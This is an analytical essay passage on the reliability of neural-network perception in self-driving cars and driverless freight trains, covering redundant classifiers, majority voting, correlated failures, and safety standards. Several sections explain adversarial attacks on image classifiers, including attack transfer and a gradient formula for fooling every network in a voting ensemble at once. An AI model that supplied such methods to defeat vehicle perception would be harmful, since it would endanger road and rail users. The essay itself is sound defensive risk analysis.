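### Attacks and past mileage

Even a perfect count of disengagements would be weak evidence of an image classifier's reliability. Disengagements can result from planning, hardware or other road users as well as perception, and an error in one perception module can cause errors in others. Companies described the cause of each event, so an analyst could pick out those that involved perception. But to calculate a pmi from them, the analyst would also need to know how many signs or pedestrians the cameras encountered, and the reports give only miles driven. Hong and colleagues note that the data also lack driving speed, road type and vehicle model, so an analyst could not adjust for harder conditions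 either.

None of the three analyses identifies a disengagement caused by an attack. Some attacks may have gone unrecognised, because if a car ignored a doctored stop sign and the driver braked, the driver would probably report an ordinary perception failure. Zheng and colleagues find that adversarial attacks are among the prominent causes of incidents in the public database of AI incidents, but those records cannot be used to estimate a rate.

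Suppose drivers would have recognised every attack and the four firms' 4.28 million miles included no attack-caused disengagements. The 3/p rule then gives a 95% upper bound of 0.7 such disengagements per million miles. This bounds q × p_attacked, the share of demands attacked times the probability of failure on an attacked demand. The product could be low because the network resists attacks or because attacks are rare.

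Conservative Bayesian inference cannot provide information about p_attacked if the test contained no attacked demands. The test results are then equally likely whatever p_attacked is, so they do not change the assessor's belief about it. Allowing for dependence with the Klotz model does not help either, because the model assumes that the failure process stays the same. If someone publishes a working sticker design, both q and the length of the runs of failures change suddenly, and the miles driven before then do not bound either.

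Engineers can learn about p_attacked by staging attacks. If a car correctly reads 300 doctored signs, chosen independently from a stated set of designs and locations, the 3/p rule supports the claim that the failure probability for that set is below 1%. The bound applies to signs drawn at random from the set, not to the design an attacker would choose.

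## Several classifiers and a vote

Showing that one perception system rarely fails can take decades of driving, so engineers have long tried to build reliable systems out of less reliable parts. In an N-version system, several separately built models do the same task, and a rule such as a majority vote combines their outputs. Makers of railway signals and aircraft used the idea for conventional software long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that the Airbus A320, A330 and A340 use differently written versions of their software, although their certification did not rely on this. Boeing decided against using different versions for the 777 because doing so would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

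### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose three classifiers each mislabel an image with probability p, and their failures are independent. The chance that one particular pair fails while the third classifier is right is p²(1 − p). There are three such pairs, and all three classifiers fail with probability p³, so a majority fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 5%, this is 0.7%, about a seventh of the failure rate of one classifier. For any odd number of versions N, the probability is the sum of

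[N! / (k!(N − k)!)] · pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

over every number of failures k from (N + 1)/2 to N. Five classifiers at p = 5% would fail as a group on 0.1% of images. At p = 50% the vote changes nothing, and above 50% it makes failure more likely.

With more than two classes, two networks that are both wrong may give different labels, which leaves no majority. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the system can do next. A Swedish railway ran two different programs for its signals around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red whenever the programs disagreed, but a car at speed has no equally safe response.

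### Images that are hard for every version

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee of NASA explained why separately built versions tend to fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all the versions developers might produce that fail on input x. For image classifiers, it is the share of possible trained networks that mislabel image x. If developers work separately, their versions fail on a given image independently, each with probability θ(x). The chance that a three-way vote fails is then

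∫ [3θ(x)² − 2θ(x)³] · Op(x) dx

where Op is the operational profile. For two versions, the chance that both fail has a simpler form:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every image is equally difficult, so the versions fail independently overall only in that case. Otherwise, when one version fails, the image is probably hard, so the others are more likely to fail too.

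The size of the effect depends on how difficulty varies. In each row below, a single network fails on 5% of images on average.

| Difficulty of the images | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images: 5% of networks fail | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| One image in 5: 25% fail; others: none | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0% |
| One image in 10: 50% fail; others: none | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| One image in 12: 60% fail; others: none | 5.4% | 5.7% | 8.3% |

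In the third row, every network has a 50% chance of being right on each of the hardest tenth of the images, and so does a majority vote. In the last row, most networks are wrong on the hard images, so a vote among more networks is wrong more often.

Eckhardt and Lee also gave a milder example, in which a version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17.

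These are averages over all the sets of versions developers might build, so a particular trio can do better or worse. The model also assumes that θ(x) and the operational profile stay fixed, but an attacker creates hard images on purpose. A perturbation that fools more than half of the networks developers might train moves an image into the last row of the table, where adding versions increases the failure rate.

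### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The classic test of independence used conventional programs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, work separately from the same specification. The students wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

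Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99.03% of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed on every one of those inputs, whereas the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3 if the two failed independently.

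Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. More than one overlooked that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other applications, and they do not conclude that voting is useless. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, 2020) conclude from this experiment and a later one that diverse versions lower the probability of failure on demand by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands would then fail together once in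 10,000 to 100,000 demands, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

Networks trained on the same images probably have even more in common than the students' programs did. If the people who labelled a training set confused two signs, every network trained on it will learn the same confusion.

### Deliberately different designs

The model by Eckhardt and Lee assumes that all versions come from the same kind of development. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each version its own method, and so its own pattern of difficulty. For two methods A and B,

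P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the images that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and the pair then does better than two independent versions would.

Suppose three networks each fail half the time on a tenth of the images, as in the third row of the table, but each network's errors fall in a different tenth. One fails on images with glare, one on images with rain and one on dark images, and no image combines these conditions. Each network still fails on 5% of images, but the vote never fails, because at least two networks classify each image correctly.

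Such a pattern is hard to arrange. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to divide methods among versions for certain systems that work as long as one version does. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule that avoids assumptions nobody can check in practice. Some evidence suggests that varying the method helps. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes a study by van der Meulen and Revilla, who paired thousands of programs written by anonymous contestants for the same programming problems. Pairs in different languages were more effective, because programmers make different mistakes in different languages.

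Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests cannot easily establish that two highly reliable versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. By the 3/p rule, confirming that figure with 95% confidence takes about 300 million demands without a joint failure, which is as many as it would take to test the pair without assuming anything about the individual versions.

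### Attacks that carry over to another network

If an attacker knows only one of the networks in a vote, the attack works only if it transfers, meaning that images made to fool the known network also fool others. In the digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, the transfer rate was 19.6% in one direction and 40.9% in the other.

Even a moderate transfer rate can defeat a three-way vote, because the attacker needs only one more network to fail. Suppose the attack always fools the known network and fools each of the other two with probability t. If those two fail independently, at least one of them fails with probability

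1 − (1 − t)²

This gives 35% for t = 19.6% and 65% for t = 40.9%. The figures fall to 19.6% and 40.9% if the other two networks fail on exactly the same images, and rise to 39% and 82% if they never fail together. Once the attacker controls one vote, differences between the other two networks can therefore help the attack, because each gives the attacker a separate chance. These figures all assume that the fooled networks output the same wrong label. If they don't, the vote produces no majority, which the system can at least detect.

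Transfer rates from one pair of digit classifiers are weak evidence for the rates between other networks. The rate depends on the architectures, the training data, the perturbation size and the attack, so engineers need to measure it for the networks they intend to combine.

### Three networks reading traffic signs

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combined three CNNs of different designs (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0). They trained all three on the same German traffic signs. They used half of the 12,630 test images to set the voting weights and the other half to test the system.

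The weights reflect how dangerous each network's mistakes are. Reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 could cause a serious accident and is scored 10. A mistake with minor effects is scored 1, and a harmless one, such as confusing a pedestrian crossing with a school crossing, is scored 0. A network's risk score is the average of these scores over all images, and its weight is inversely proportional to that average. The weights are 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0.

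The team compared several voting rules. In a majority vote, they used AlexNet's label whenever all three networks disagreed. Weighted voting adds up the weights of the networks that predict each label. Weighted soft voting multiplies each network's class probabilities by its weight and adds the results, so a confident network counts for more than an uncertain one. GPT-4o, a language model, also suggested weights of 0.206, 0.375 and 0.419.

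The attacks were FGSM and PGD at perturbation sizes of 0.03 and 0.05. FGSM did little harm, reducing the accuracy of each network by at most 2.1 percentage points. PGD with ten steps was much more damaging:

| Classifier or voting rule | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD at 0.03 | Severe errors, PGD at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 46.90% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.34% | 56.77% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 55.47% | 118 |
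| Majority | 97.89% | 61.74% | 338 |
| Weighted | 98.16% | 60.74% | 62 |
| Weighted, GPT-4o's weights | 98.29% | 60.90% | 63 |
| Weighted soft | 98.35% | 62.20% | 48 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the vote is markedly more robust than a single network. They compare the vote with AlexNet, the weakest of the three networks, which makes the gain look large.

On clean images, the three networks' failures were far from independent. If they had been independent, two or more networks would have failed together on 0.30% of images, given their individual error rates. The majority vote was wrong on 2.11%, seven times as many, and EfficientNetB0 alone was wrong on only 1.84%. Much of the problem was the rule for cases where all three networks disagreed. With GPT-4o's weights, EfficientNetB0 decides these cases, and any two networks that agree still outweigh the third. Changing only the tie-breaker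 in this way lowered the vote's error rate to 1.71%. Under PGD, it cut severe errors from 338 to 63.

The results under attack are harder to interpret. EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the total weight in the weighted vote, so the vote must always return its label. Their rows match exactly on clean images, but under PGD EfficientNetB0 scores 55.47% alone and the weighted vote scores 60.74%. The two PGD results must come from different attacked images, unless EfficientNetB0's weight fell below one half when the team redrew the test sets.

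On the images used for the vote, EfficientNetB0 alone probably scored 60.74%, so weighted soft voting added about 1.5 percentage points to the accuracy and reduced severe errors from 62 to 48. These gains are much smaller than a comparison with the single-network rows suggests, because those rows are not based on the same images.

Gao and colleagues do not state which network they used to create the attacked images for the vote. It may have been AlexNet, since its results are identical in both tests. If so, the images that gave AlexNet a 53% error rate also raised EfficientNetB0's from 1.84% on clean images to 39%, which would be a high transfer rate between two quite different designs.

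The attack was also weak. On RobustBench, a normally trained network has 0% accuracy under attack at a perturbation size of 8/255, or 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. If the traffic-sign team used the same scale, their undefended networks kept about half their accuracy at almost the same size. The images and attacks differ, but a stronger attack would probably have lowered every score in the PGD columns. The team also did not test an attack on the vote as a whole.

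### Measuring shared errors

In 2019, Machida, one of the traffic-sign researchers, proposed a way to measure the dependence between classifiers without choosing a voting rule. The method uses coverage, the share of images that at least one classifier labels correctly, and certainty, the share that all classifiers label correctly.

If three classifiers each have a 5% error rate and err independently, at least one is right on 99.99% of images (coverage) and all three are right on 85.7% (certainty). If each instead has an independent 50% chance of error on a tenth of the images and makes no errors on the rest, coverage falls to 98.75% and certainty rises to 91.25%. Higher certainty can therefore be a bad sign, because it may mean that the classifiers fail on the same images.

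Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, extended both metrics to detectors, which must find several objects in one image. They count missed objects and false detections separately for every object. For each image, they calculate the share of objects on which all versions are wrong and the share on which at least one is wrong. Subtracting the averages of these shares from 1 gives the new coverage and certainty. They argue that

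certainty ≤ reliability of the combined system ≤ coverage

because no voting rule can correct an error that all versions share, and none discards a detection on which all versions are right. Their definition of reliability counts only wrong outputs, so a system that withholds an uncertain result has not failed. Eckhardt and Lee counted the loss of a majority as a failure, because a critical system may have nothing to fall back on.

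In the case study, a simulated car drove through a town in CARLA, a driving simulator, while each of its cameras recorded 2,000 images. Nagao and Machida tested all 21 pairs and all 35 trios from a pool of seven detectors. The published metrics also show how much of a typical detector's error its partner shares, since the average error rate of a pair is halfway between "both wrong" and "at least one wrong":

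| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Share of errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 23.2% | 77% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 27.5% | 52% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | 36% |

The average error rate is between 18% and 20% in every row. If errors were independent, each detector would share about that percentage of its errors with the other detector in its pair. Even the most different pair shares almost twice that percentage, and two detectors from the YOLO family share about four times that percentage.

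Adding cameras raised coverage less than adding detectors. Five cameras mounted within 1.2 metres of each other, all feeding YOLOv8n, raised coverage from 80.6% to 90.3%, while five detectors running on images from one camera raised it to 95.6%. Against an attacker, the extra cameras may add even less, because they would all capture the same doctored sign and feed it to the same network.

A simple vote can perform poorly even when coverage is high. The best trio had a coverage of 94.7%, but the best trio under majority voting had a mean average precision (a common measure of detection quality) of only 0.571, while the detector RetinaNet alone scored 0.588. Keeping every detection that any of the three made gave 0.593 at best. A vote of four detectors scored 0.609, but adding a weak fifth lowered the score to 0.559.

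The study includes no attacks, so its coverage figures describe only ordinary driving. An attacker tries to create errors that the versions share, and such errors lower the upper limit itself. Recalculating coverage on attacked images would show by how much.

### Restoring damaged versions

A hardware fault or an intruder could also corrupt a version while it runs, for instance by changing its stored weights. Mendonça, Machida and Völp have therefore modelled perception systems that periodically restore their versions to a clean state. Engineers of conventional software call this rejuvenation and use it to clear errors that build up in memory.

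A simplified calculation shows how a restoration schedule can help. Suppose each of three versions becomes corrupted once in 100 hours on average, a corrupted version is always wrong, and a clean one is always right. Without restoration, the chance that a majority is corrupted reaches 50% after 69 hours and continues to rise. If the system restores all three every ten hours, each version is corrupted 4.8% of the time, and a majority is corrupted 0.9% of the time.

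The lower figure depends on the versions being corrupted separately. An intruder who can change one set of weights may be able to change all three at once, and the system would then fail 4.8% of the time. Shorter intervals would still help, because they limit how long the damage lasts.

Restoring a network does not help against an adversarial image, because the restored network has the same weights and gives the doctored sign the same wrong label. Changing the input is more promising. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini describe an experiment by Ammann and Knight, who took inputs that had caused failures in the 27 student programs and reran them with slightly different values. Depending on the fault, the second attempt failed between 0% and 99% of the time. A network could similarly classify several slightly altered copies of an image, but an attacker can take the alterations into account when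 designing the image, as the tests of the noise-and-filter defence by Stalder and colleagues showed.

### One attack against every version

The strongest objection to voting is that attackers need not rely on transfer. If they have copies of all the networks, they can look for a single change that fools enough of them at once. A soft vote makes this easy, because the weighted average of the networks' outputs is itself a smooth function of the pixels, and PGD can follow its gradient as if it belonged to one network. Counting labels gives no useful gradient, but the attacker can add up the networks' losses instead. The one-step version is

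x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L₁ + ∇ₓ L₂ + ∇ₓ L₃)

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the losses of the three networks.

The linear argument behind FGSM, in which an attack shifts a network's score by εmn, gives an idea of how much diversity among the classifiers can help. If all weights have the same size m and their signs are unrelated from one network to the next, an attack on one network shifts the other networks' scores by about zero on average, so transfer is negligible.

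Suppose the attacker targets two networks whose signs agree on half of the pixels. Changing those pixels shifts both scores by εmn/2. On the other half, the attacker can follow each network's sign equally often, so the effects cancel. Both scores therefore move half as far as in an attack on a single network. For larger groups, the attacker moves each pixel according to the sign shared by most of the targeted networks.

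| Networks in the vote | Networks the attacker must fool | Shift in each, compared with attacking one network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 50% |
| 9 | 5 | 38% |
| 25 | 13 | 23% |

In this model, an attacker facing three completely unrelated networks must double the perturbation size, and one facing 25 must make it about 4.4 times as large. This gain is worthwhile, but far smaller than we would expect from treating the networks as independent and multiplying probabilities. Real networks are not linear, and those trained for the same task probably have related gradients, which would make a joint attack easier.

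Experience with real defences supports the objection. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, including ensembles of networks, one of which was trained to make its members' outputs diverse.

Defenders of diversity can reply that few attackers will have copies of every network, and that versions can differ in more than their weights. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend different training data, architectures and development tools, and sensors from different manufacturers on separate channels. Different types of sensor probably offer the best protection. A printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from a camera does not change the distance that a lidar measures using reflected laser light, so the attacker has to defeat both sensors at once. But lidar does not help much with reading the number on a speed-limit sign, so the vehicle would need another source for that, such as a map.

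Bloomfield and colleagues warn that extra channels also increase complexity and give attackers more places to attack. Their test vehicle, a converted golf cart, measured distance with a stereo camera and a lidar. Two channels cannot form a majority, so the designers trusted the lidar more and used the camera as a check.

Retraining can undo diversity that engineers have already measured. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks in computer traffic, and its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%. But nearly half of its remaining errors, 784 in all, were on cases it had previously got right. If a camera network had been handling cases where the lidar fails, such a change could make both fail on the same input, even as the camera network's average accuracy improved. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood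 examine a similar conflict in conventional software, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Adversarial training on one shared set of attacked images could have the same effect on networks.

Certified guarantees also hold against joint attacks. If two of three networks are certified to label an image correctly under every perturbation within ε, no such perturbation can make the majority vote wrong. The share of images for which at least two networks have this certification is therefore a lower bound on the vote's worst-case accuracy.

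At present, this guarantee would add little at 8/255, the perturbation size that RobustBench uses. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports a certified accuracy of 35.84% at that size. If three networks each had this accuracy and their proofs covered the same images, the vote's certified accuracy would also be 35.84%. If the proofs were independent across networks, it would drop to 29%, because each network fails to certify more than half of the images and a majority vote increases any failure rate above 50%. At 2/255, where the reported certified accuracy is 65.08%, independent proofs would raise the vote's certified accuracy to 72%.

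## Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

Computer scientists have used redundant classifiers to estimate how safely a train could run without a driver. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates how often a camera system would miss an obstacle on the track. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) revises the calculation and adds a method for testing the network. It starts with classifiers that miss one obstacle in 25 and arrives at a system that misses one in about three billion hours.

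The freight train has no driver or other staff on board and runs on ordinary open track. The signalling system keeps other trains out of its way, so the cameras only have to find unexpected obstacles such as people, fallen trees and cars on level crossings. The analysis covers speeds up to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable error rates for camera-based detection on faster trains.

### From an error probability to a hazard rate

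The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. In railway engineering, the hazard rate is how often such a situation arises per hour. The term has a different meaning in survival models.

The system has six channels in three modules of two, and each channel has its own camera and recognition program. In each module, one channel uses a CNN and the other uses conventional image processing or a differently trained network. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel finds one, so the module misses an obstacle only if both channels do. A second voter lets the train continue only if all three modules report a clear track.

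Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses an obstacle with probability 0.04, that the channels fail independently, and that the train meets an obstacle or badly degraded images twice a day. All six channels must fail for the system to miss an obstacle, so

hazard rate = (2/24) × 0.04⁶ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

| System | Chance of missing an obstacle | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
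| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The target is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Two modules exceed it by a factor of about two, while three modules are almost 300 times better than required.

The team also drew a fault tree to show which events could lead to the hazard, and built a Markov model in which each module moves between states at set rates. The model includes faults in sensors, wiring and the modules' voters, but these hardly affect the result for one module. The formula for three modules leaves out the final voter. If that voter wrongly reported a clear track in more than about four of every billion encounters, it would cause more missed obstacles than the classifiers.

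The 4% comes from published error rates, which suggested that neither CNNs nor conventional programs could get below 2%. Even if each channel missed 10% of obstacles, the hazard rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁸, still within the target.

The disadvantage of the unanimous vote is false alarms. If each channel wrongly reports an obstacle in 2% of clear images and the errors are independent, at least one of the six channels will raise a false alarm in 11% of clear images. Peleska and colleagues hope to replace the unanimous vote with a majority vote among the three modules once the channels improve. For the system to meet the target with a majority vote, each channel could miss no more than about 2.5% of obstacles.

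### Bounding the network's error

The simplest way to estimate a channel's error probability is to show it n independently chosen obstacle images and count the misses. If it misses a share p̂ of them, the true probability is, with 99.9% confidence, at most

p̂ + 1/(2n) + 3.09 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For a measured error of 4% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, this takes 367,702 images. Estimating the hazard rate doesn't require such precision. A margin of one percentage point would take about 3,800 images, and an error of 5% instead of 4% would raise the hazard rate only to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹.

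Peleska and colleagues see a more serious problem in the word "independently". A network may not distinguish images as people do, so a varied selection of obstacles could still leave parts of the network untested. They group images by their content and the network's result, then divide each group into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if a path of straight segments connects them in the space of possible images and the network's result stays the same along that path.

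The test must include at least one image from every known class. Working out how many images this takes is the coupon collector's problem, like asking how many packets someone must buy to complete a sticker album. With two equally common stickers, the average is three packets. For classes with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the average number of images is

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−pₘx))] dx

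No public collection of railway obstacle images existed when the team wrote the report, so they illustrated the method with invented numbers. They assumed ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, which makes 330 error classes, each with a probability of about 0.00012. Covering all of them takes 52,617 images on average. In simulations, batches of 90,000 images always covered every class. With five batches, or 450,000 images, the 99.9% upper limit on a 2% error rate was about 2.1%.

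These figures depend heavily on the number of error classes. If each combination had 3,000 classes of each kind of error instead of three, and the overall error rate stayed the same, covering them all would take about 110 million images on average.

The team also concluded from simulations that an undiscovered class could have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. A test of 450,000 images would miss a class that common about 1% of the time, so at the 99.9% confidence used elsewhere, the limit is about 1.5 in 100,000. Either figure is negligible next to an error rate of 2%. Both assume that images are drawn as in ordinary use, so they don't apply to images an attacker chooses.

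The report's experiment used handwritten digits from MNIST as obstacles and images of white noise as clear track. The network missed 6 of 60,000 training images (0.01%) and 52 of 10,000 test images (0.52%). These results don't justify Peleska and colleagues' conclusion that the network is suitable for a freight train's detection system, because finding a digit is much easier than finding a person on a railway line at dusk.

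### Where the calculation assumes independence

The case for hardware independence is reasonable, because the two channels in a module have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and no communication links between them. Gleirscher and colleagues name bad weather as the one unavoidable common cause of failure. They expect at least one channel to detect when fog removes all shapes from its images or snow turns them into white noise, and the train then stops. Thin fog is harder, because it could hide a distant person while the image still looks normal.

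The team can multiply 0.04 by 0.04 only if the recognition programs also fail independently. To check this, they propose using an explanation method that finds the pixels responsible for each program's result. One program might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. Engineers would record these pixels as grids of ones and zeros and use a chi-squared test to check whether the two programs' grids are independent. If they aren't, the engineers would retrain the network or change its structure.

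Programs that detect obstacles for independent reasons can still miss the same ones, because darkness can hide the wheels and the grille together. The team's conclusion that the programs also miss obstacles independently therefore doesn't follow. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, images that are hard for every program produce shared failures. Suppose one encounter in ten is hard, and each channel misses 40% of the hard obstacles and detects all the others. Each channel still misses 4% overall, but all six miss together in 0.1 × 0.4⁶, or 0.04%, of encounters. The hazard rate is then 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 100,000 times the calculated figure and about 340 times the target.

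Counting the images that both channels miss would be a more direct test. On 367,702 obstacle images, two independent channels with 4% error rates should have about 590 misses in common. In the example with hard images, they would have about 5,900 in common, so the dependence would be obvious.

The same count can't confirm independence across the whole system, because independent modules would rarely fail together. Two would both fail on about one of the 367,702 images, and all three on about 0.0015. The team describes its chi-squared test only for the two channels within a module, and relies on different training and software for independence between modules. The hazard rate would exceed the target if more than 3 in 100,000 of a channel's misses were shared by all six channels.

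### Safety targets and standards

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that work continuously, SIL 3 corresponds to between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. The European railway standard EN 50129 uses the same ranges. The calculated rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour is better than SIL 4 requires, and is below 10⁻⁹, the lowest rate that IEC 61508 allows a single system to claim.

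Gleirscher and colleagues chose the upper end of SIL 3 as their target because freight train collisions endanger fewer people than passenger train collisions. Peleska and colleagues add that this argument may not hold for dangerous goods, which would still need a driver on board. European railway standards did not yet cover driverless trains on open track, so the target is unofficial, but the team expects any future requirement to be no stricter.

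A larger problem for certification is that under EN 50129, redundancy counts as a safety argument only against random hardware faults. A CNN's errors are systematic, because the same image always produces the same result. The team therefore turns to ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system performs inadequately without any fault. Both allow for errors that remain after training. But ANSI/UL 4600 gives no numerical target, so the team has to combine one from the railway field with another standard's treatment of classifier errors.

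Newer documents address neural networks more directly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI system and its data, and to support a safety argument with evidence. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 surveys statistical, formal and empirical assessment methods, and Part 2 explains how to use formal methods, which include the proofs used to establish certified accuracy. None of these documents sets an acceptable hourly failure rate.

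Later railway projects have also worked on evidence that AI components are safe. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) breaks each concern about a component into goals and requirements that engineers can verify. Its example is a network that marks the track in camera images for a driverless regional train. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues add a program that checks the perception system's results while the train is running. They tested it on signal detection in a simulation that combined real AI output with a formal model of the train's steering system.

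Several standards treat deliberate attack as a security matter. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. ISO/SAE 21434 covers them for road vehicles, and the technical specification CLC/TS 50701 covers them for railways. IEC 61508 calls for a security threat analysis if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable. Under ISO/SAE 21434, analysts rate the feasibility of an attack on a scale from very low to high. The rating helps them decide which protections to add, but they can't use it to calculate a hazard rate.

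### An attack as a common cause

The freight-train analysis includes hardware faults, bad weather and the classifiers' remaining errors in its fault tree, but not deliberate perturbation by an attacker. Gleirscher and colleagues do, however, recommend checking the network for adversarial examples, by which they mean pairs of similar images where the network recognises only one as an obstacle. This preliminary check adds no term to the hazard rate and is meant to avoid repeating the long statistical tests after retraining.

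A simple example shows how much such a term could matter. Two independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands fail together once in 100 million. Now let an attack that always defeats both be present on a share q of demands. With p as each channel's failure probability on the other demands,

P(both fail) = (1 − q) · p² + q

If the share of demands under attack, q, is one in 100,000, both channels fail together about once in 100,000 demands. The attack causes about 1,000 times as many joint failures as chance does.

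| System | Joint failures by chance, per billion demands | Joint failures from the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 |
| Each channel ten times more reliable | 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Third channel added, which the attack also defeats | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Attack defeats the second channel only once in 100 attempts | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Attack present once in 100 million demands | 10 | 10 | 20 |

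Making the channels more reliable on ordinary images, or adding another with the same weakness, barely changes the total risk of failure. That risk falls almost in proportion to how often the attack occurs and how likely it is to defeat every channel, until chance failures start to matter.

For the freight train, the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows the system to miss about one obstacle in 830,000. The calculated errors use less than 1% of this allowance, leaving the rest for common causes. For a fleet of 1,000 trains running around the clock, the allowance is just under one missed obstacle a year, so a single successful attack each year would put the fleet over its target.

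An attacker would have to hide an obstacle from six cameras and several different recognition programs, which is harder than fooling one network. But all six channels view the same object in visible light, so a disguise that matches the background could hide it from all of them. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar to reduce the hazard rate further.

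## From misread images to system failures

The freight-train calculation counts each obstacle as one demand, but the cameras record many images of an obstacle before the train reaches it. The recognition programs can misread some of those images without harm, as long as they detect the obstacle in time. But a single cause can also make them misread every image. The system's failure rate can therefore be far lower or far higher than the error rate per image suggests.

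Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, separate the steps in between. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a degraded camera sensor. It can cause an error, such as a noisy image, which can cause a further error, such as a missed pedestrian. The failure comes at the end, when the car does not brake. (The first author here is Fenglian Pan, whereas Rong Pan was first author of the reanalysis of California's disengagements.)

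### Errors that spread between modules

*Reliability modeling for perception systems in autonomous vehicles* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this chain in a simulated car. One module detects objects in 2D camera images and another in 3D lidar data. A localisation module combines their results to locate each object. The team injected errors into both detectors and recorded when each of the three modules went wrong.

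Zheng and colleagues, who distribute the data, list seven 20-second scenarios. Four had constant weather: clear, snow, rain or fog. In the other three, snow, rain or fog was intermittent, and the team injected errors only during the last ten seconds.

An NHPP lets the rate of localisation errors change with time, but takes no account of what the detectors are doing. The triggering model adds that link. The rate of localisation errors at time t is a baseline plus a contribution from every earlier detection error:

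λ(t) = μ + Σ αβ · e^(−β(t − tⱼ))

Here μ is the rate at which localisation fails by itself, and tⱼ is the time of detection error j. Each detection error triggers α extra localisation errors on average. Its influence fades because the car keeps receiving new data that correct or replace the old, and β sets how quickly this happens. Each detector can have its own α and β.

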